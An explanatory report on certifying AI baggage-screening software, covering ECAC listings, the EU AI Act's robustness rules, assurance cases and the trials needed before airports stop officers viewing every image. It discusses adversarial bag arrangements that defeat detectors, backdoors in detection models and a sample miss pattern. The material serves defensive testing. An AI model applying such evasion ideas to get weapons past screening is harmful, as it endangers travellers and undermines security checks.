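ECAC's results apply only to the listed configuration. For prohibited-items software, this means a particular detection algorithm, scanner, set of trays and "concept of operations" (a document that describes how staff use the equipment). The table covers three editions of the list, published in January (ECAC, 2026), April (ECAC, 2026) and July (ECAC, 2026).

| Edition | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
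|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Algorithm 41.11.0, two scanners, three trays | Not listed |
| 10 April | The same, with one tray's part number corrected | Algorithm 20-72-11, one scanner, three trays |
| 28 July | No further change | Algorithms 20-72-11 and 20-78-41, two scanner models, six tray part numbers |

Smiths Detection's entry grew considerably in less than four months. ECAC marks the 20 May date as a configuration change that its management group accepted as "not-affecting detection". The July date has no such mark and may record a new test. The dates alone don't show which update added the second algorithm, and ECAC doesn't publish the evidence for either decision.

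Other lists give the most weight to the detection algorithm. ECAC (2026) gives two versions of one Analogic algorithm separate entries in the hold baggage list, dated July 2025 and February 2026. It also lists three versions of one body scanner's general software under a single version of the detection software. An entry can also last for years. One cabin-baggage scanner that first appeared in 2017 had two more changes accepted in 2026 (ECAC, 2026).

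That scanner, SureScan's Detect 1000, gained a second role in November, when ECAC added prohibited-items software from BigBear.ai for use with it, as Scott (2026) reports in *BigBear.ai (NYSE: BBAI) Joins Exclusive Two-Member Club*. Dutch approval had again come first.

A national authority can go beyond ECAC's list when it approves trays. In July the Italian authority approved two makes, OneTray and Cassioli, that ECAC's list of the same month doesn't name. Passenger Terminal Today gives no number of trials for either. A hundred scans without a miss would show only that the miss rate with a new tray was below about 3%.

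Testing can also delay improvements. EU airports were due to upgrade the algorithms in their trace detectors, which look for chemical residue on bags, by October 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) postponed the deadline by at least a year because the laboratories hadn't finished testing. If researchers found a new way to hide a knife, an approved fix might take just as long. Airports could go back to viewing every image in the meantime.

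### The missing public answer on adversarial tests

EU law creates three standards for prohibited-items software but puts their content in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005. The public regulation contains no detection rate, false-alarm limit or attack method. Manufacturers can see the classified parts only if they need to know them. ECAC's public description of the CEP doesn't mention adversarial testing. The laboratories may still do it, because the standards are restricted and the public description may not cover every test.

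The United States also keeps its detection standards classified. A government laboratory in Atlantic City tests how well scanners detect explosives, the TSA separately checks how the equipment works within a checkpoint, and airport trials follow. Approval can also have stages, and Passenger Terminal Today's *UK Department for Transport approves Smiths Detection checked baggage and cargo screener* describes one scanner's move from the "Approved" to the "Qualified" section of the TSA's cargo list. The TSA joined the CEP as an associated authority in June 2025, but the announcement doesn't mean that the TSA accepts a European pass in place of its own tests.

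Passing a test before installation doesn't guarantee later performance. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that the TSA wasn't checking whether equipment still met its detection requirements after deployment. Earlier laboratory tests on trace detectors taken from airports had shown that some no longer met the requirements. EU law requires routine testing of each machine, but a test that confirms normal operation may not detect a small rise in the miss rate.

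Authorities have good reason to keep detection limits secret, because a smuggler who knew them could pack just below them. But authorities could publish whether anyone searched a scanner for weaknesses, for how long and on which version, without helping anyone defeat it. Until they do, an airport can ask its national authority for this information, since the authority receives fuller reports than the public does.

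### What the EU AI Act changes

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring adversarial testing. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording covers backdoors, altered images and posters made to fool the model. Article 9 also requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

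The Act does not specify an attack budget, search time or miss rate. Its phrase "where appropriate" also lets a developer argue that a particular attack is too unlikely to test. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late.

That delay is the main reason lawmakers changed the Act's dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

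| Setting | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage scanners | Indirectly: the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for security equipment | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Road vehicles, trains and aircraft | Indirectly, through the laws for each sector | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Machinery, including many robots | The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
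| Medical devices | Directly, if the device needs an independent assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems solely for military, defence or national security use | Not at all | Not applicable |

A vendor of baggage software therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 15 directly. The Commission must consider the article whenever it adopts new technical rules for AI in security equipment, but it could do so without requiring an adversarial test. If it did require one, the details would probably go into the restricted decision, which the public can't read.

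Medical software has a different loophole. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a product before August 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software that outlines tumours could therefore remain on sale for years without a test against altered scans, and a vendor might delay an improvement to keep the exemption.

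Military systems are excluded from these rules, but armed forces can have their own. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for tests that give confidence that weapons will work against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. This is closer to a demand for adversarial testing than anything in the public aviation rules. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only marks objects for an analyst.

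### Medical devices and vehicles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Its guidance is advisory, although a company that ignores it may have to justify its choice. Vehicle makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The technical standards in the table below are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

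| Text | Status | Accidental failures | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Issued as a draft in January 2025 | Asks for performance results across relevant patients and conditions, and a plan for monitoring | Lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider |
| FDA guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices | Final version revised in June 2025 | Not its subject | Recommends threat modelling and penetration testing |
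| ISO 21448, on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions | Published in 2022 | Covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough, such as poor vision in low sun | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a provisional specification | Covers errors in AI components and asks for an assurance argument | Leaves cybersecurity mainly to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 |
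| UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Requires a safety case but sets no pass mark | Requires a security plan but leaves most of its content open |

Under this division of work, both teams could meet their own standards while nobody tests whether a hostile poster makes the model miss a pedestrian. The safety team follows ISO 21448 and may treat the poster as a security problem. The security team looks for ways into the car's computers and network, and a poster attack doesn't need one. A manufacturer can prevent this by making one person responsible for testing against physical attacks on the cameras.

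### How an assurance case works

An assurance case brings such results together in a written argument that others can challenge. Its main parts are a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the doubts that remain.

Suppose the claim is that a scanner misses fewer than 0.5% of knives in ordinary bags. The evidence is 598 trials without a miss. The argument is that the trials were independent and resembled the bags travellers pack, so the statistical limit applies. A reviewer then discovers that the testers used only six different knives. The team can run more trials, narrow the claim to knives like those six, or report the doubt to whoever decides on release. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), call a doubt that would overturn an argument a "defeater" and recommend looking for them systematically.

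Researchers at the University of York published a method for machine learning in 2021. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument:

1. **Scope.** Describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements that the model must help meet.
2. **Requirements.** Turn these into requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
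3. **Data.** Show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. **Verification.** Test the model on data that the developers haven't seen.
6. **Deployment.** Test the model inside the full system and plan for its errors.

The order of the stages helps expose weaknesses. Excellent results at the fifth stage prove little if the team wrote the wrong requirement at the second, for instance by asking for a high mIoU when the alarm depends on finding each knife. The team then has to correct the requirement and repeat the later stages.

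AMLAS mainly addresses safety, and its robustness requirements concern ordinary variations such as changes in lighting. For a baggage scanner, the team has to add the threat model at the first stage, checks for tampering at the third and fourth, and a search for attacks at the fifth.

A well-organised assurance case can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its operators had a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who drew up the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An airport whose software has assisted officers for years without a known disaster could make the same mistake. It should pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument and report to whoever decides whether to release the software.

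### Ending the review of every image

The invented airport from earlier finds 200 prohibited weapons a year among two million bags and tolerates one getting through. Its officers view every image with help from the software, and management wants to switch to alarm-only viewing. The top claim might read: "For the next 12 months, with the listed software, scanners and trays, alarm-only viewing will let through no more than one prohibited weapon on average." The table breaks this into smaller claims and adds some that the wording leaves out.

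| Claim | Evidence needed | A doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every lane matches the approved configuration | File hashes, tray part numbers and the official listing | A supplier may have replaced some trays |
| 2. The software rarely misses weapons in ordinary bags | Trials with many different knives and firearms | The test bags may not resemble those at this airport |
| 3. The best arrangement that testers can find gets through less than 5% of the time | A full search and freshly rebuilt bags | The testers may have stopped too early |
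| 4. Nobody has planted a backdoor | Records of the data, inspected samples and a search for triggers | A well-hidden backdoor could escape every check |
| 5. Officers weren't catching other dangerous things | A year of officers' finds, compared with the software's alarms | Officers may not have recorded everything |
| 6. Officers handle alarms correctly at busy times | Covert tests with real items | Staff may have recognised the testers |
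| 7. The airport will notice a failure and can restore full review | Planted weapons and a practice return to full review | Officers may lose the skill |

An ECAC listing helps with the first claim and partly with the second. It can't settle the fifth, sixth or seventh, because they concern the airport's staff and passengers. For the third, the airport needs to get an answer from its authority or vendor, or do its own search.

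Testing each claim separately would not show that the limits together allow too many misses. The 0.5% limit for ordinary bags allows one miss among 200 weapons, which uses the whole allowance of one miss a year. Suppose four of the 200 weapons belong to smugglers whose arrangement gets through 5% of the time. They add an expected 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 misses a year, which leaves 0.8 for the other 196 weapons. The ordinary limit must therefore fall to 0.8 / 196, or about 0.41%, and confirming it takes 733 trials without a miss instead of 598.

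The airport also needs the results for knives and firearms to both be right. Having 95% confidence in each result guarantees only 90% confidence that both are right. To have 95% confidence in both, the team needs 97.5% in each, which raises the number of trials to 902 per weapon type.

### What officers were catching

The fifth claim is easy to overlook because a test of the software covers only what the software is supposed to find. An officer who looks at every image may also notice a banned item that isn't on the software's list, or a bag that looks wrong, and these finds are lost when nobody opens the image.

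Suppose officers stopped 3,000 items last year and the software would have flagged 2,940 of them. Even with a 98% match, the team has to examine the other 60 one by one. If they are all oversized bottles of shampoo, the airport may accept missing them. If five are stun guns and the software isn't designed to detect stun guns, the airport needs another way to find them before it changes the procedure.

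A three-month trial can help collect this evidence. Officers still view every image, while the system records which ones it would have hidden. With 500,000 bags, the airport would estimate the false-alarm rate precisely and learn how the workload varies through the day.

The trial would provide much less evidence about missed weapons. About 50 weapons would come through in three months, and officers might find 80% of those that the software missed. If officers found no missed weapons, the airport could conclude with 95% confidence only that the software's miss rate was below about 7.3%. That is about 18 times the 0.41% limit, so a successful trial period can't replace the weapon trials.

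### Gaps that should block release

The airport should decide in advance which gaps would stop the change, for the same reason that it sets the pass mark in advance. Officers should continue to view every image if any of these is true:

- Nobody has searched for arrangements that defeat the software, or the search was still finding better ones when it ended.
- A known arrangement gets through more than 5% of the time and the vendor hasn't fixed it.
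- The software doesn't look for a dangerous item that officers have been finding.
- The vendor can change the detection algorithm without the airport's agreement.
- The airport doesn't have enough trained officers to return to full review at its busiest hour.

A smaller gap may need only a condition of use. If one terminal has unlisted trays, officers there can keep viewing every image while the other terminals change over. Other sensible conditions are random checks of images without alarms, regular tests with planted weapons, and an end date by which the airport must renew the case.

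The evidence for the fourth claim will never be complete, because no set of tests can exclude every backdoor. The team should list the checks, their known blind spots and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, rather than write "the model contains no backdoor" and attach a clean search result as proof. If the vendor refuses to disclose where its training data came from, the airport has little basis for accepting that risk.

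### Retesting after a change

Any change to the system can make part of the evidence out of date. Repeating every test after each small update would be so expensive that vendors might stop making improvements, so the assurance case should record which results depend on which component.

| Change | What to repeat | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New detection algorithm or retrained weights | Weapon trials, attack search, backdoor checks and comparison with officers' finds | Staff tests, if the alarm rate stays similar |
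| New general software with the same detection algorithm | A replay of stored raw scans, which should give identical results | Everything else, if they do |
| New tray | Weapon trials and rebuilt attack bags in that tray | Backdoor checks |
| New scanner model | Weapon trials, attack search and false-alarm count on that model | Checks on the training data, if the weights are the same |
| New type of weapon | Trials and an attack search with that weapon | Results for other weapons |
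| New attack method or leaked weights | Attack search | Weapon trials in ordinary bags |
| More passengers or fewer officers | Alarm handling and the practice return to full review | Tests of the software alone |

Software that keeps learning in use doesn't fit this scheme. EU rules require the installed software to match its entry in an official database, so any learning has to happen away from the security lanes, and the updated software has to be installed there as a fixed, numbered version. A vendor that advertises self-learning algorithms, such as those Passenger Terminal Today describes at Maastricht Aachen Airport, should be able to explain how it meets this requirement.

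The FDA also speeds up changes by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. An aviation authority could do something similar for retraining on new trays or weapons, provided that an independent team repeats the attack search each time. Otherwise, a vendor could follow its plan and still introduce a weakness that the planned tests don't cover.

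When a new version arrives, the team should run it and the old one on the same stored scans. Suppose the old version misses 20 weapons in 5,000 scans and the new version misses 15, but the old version found nine of those 15. The team should examine the nine before it installs the update. If these misses share a feature, such as a thin blade lying flat against a laptop, a smuggler could learn to reproduce it.
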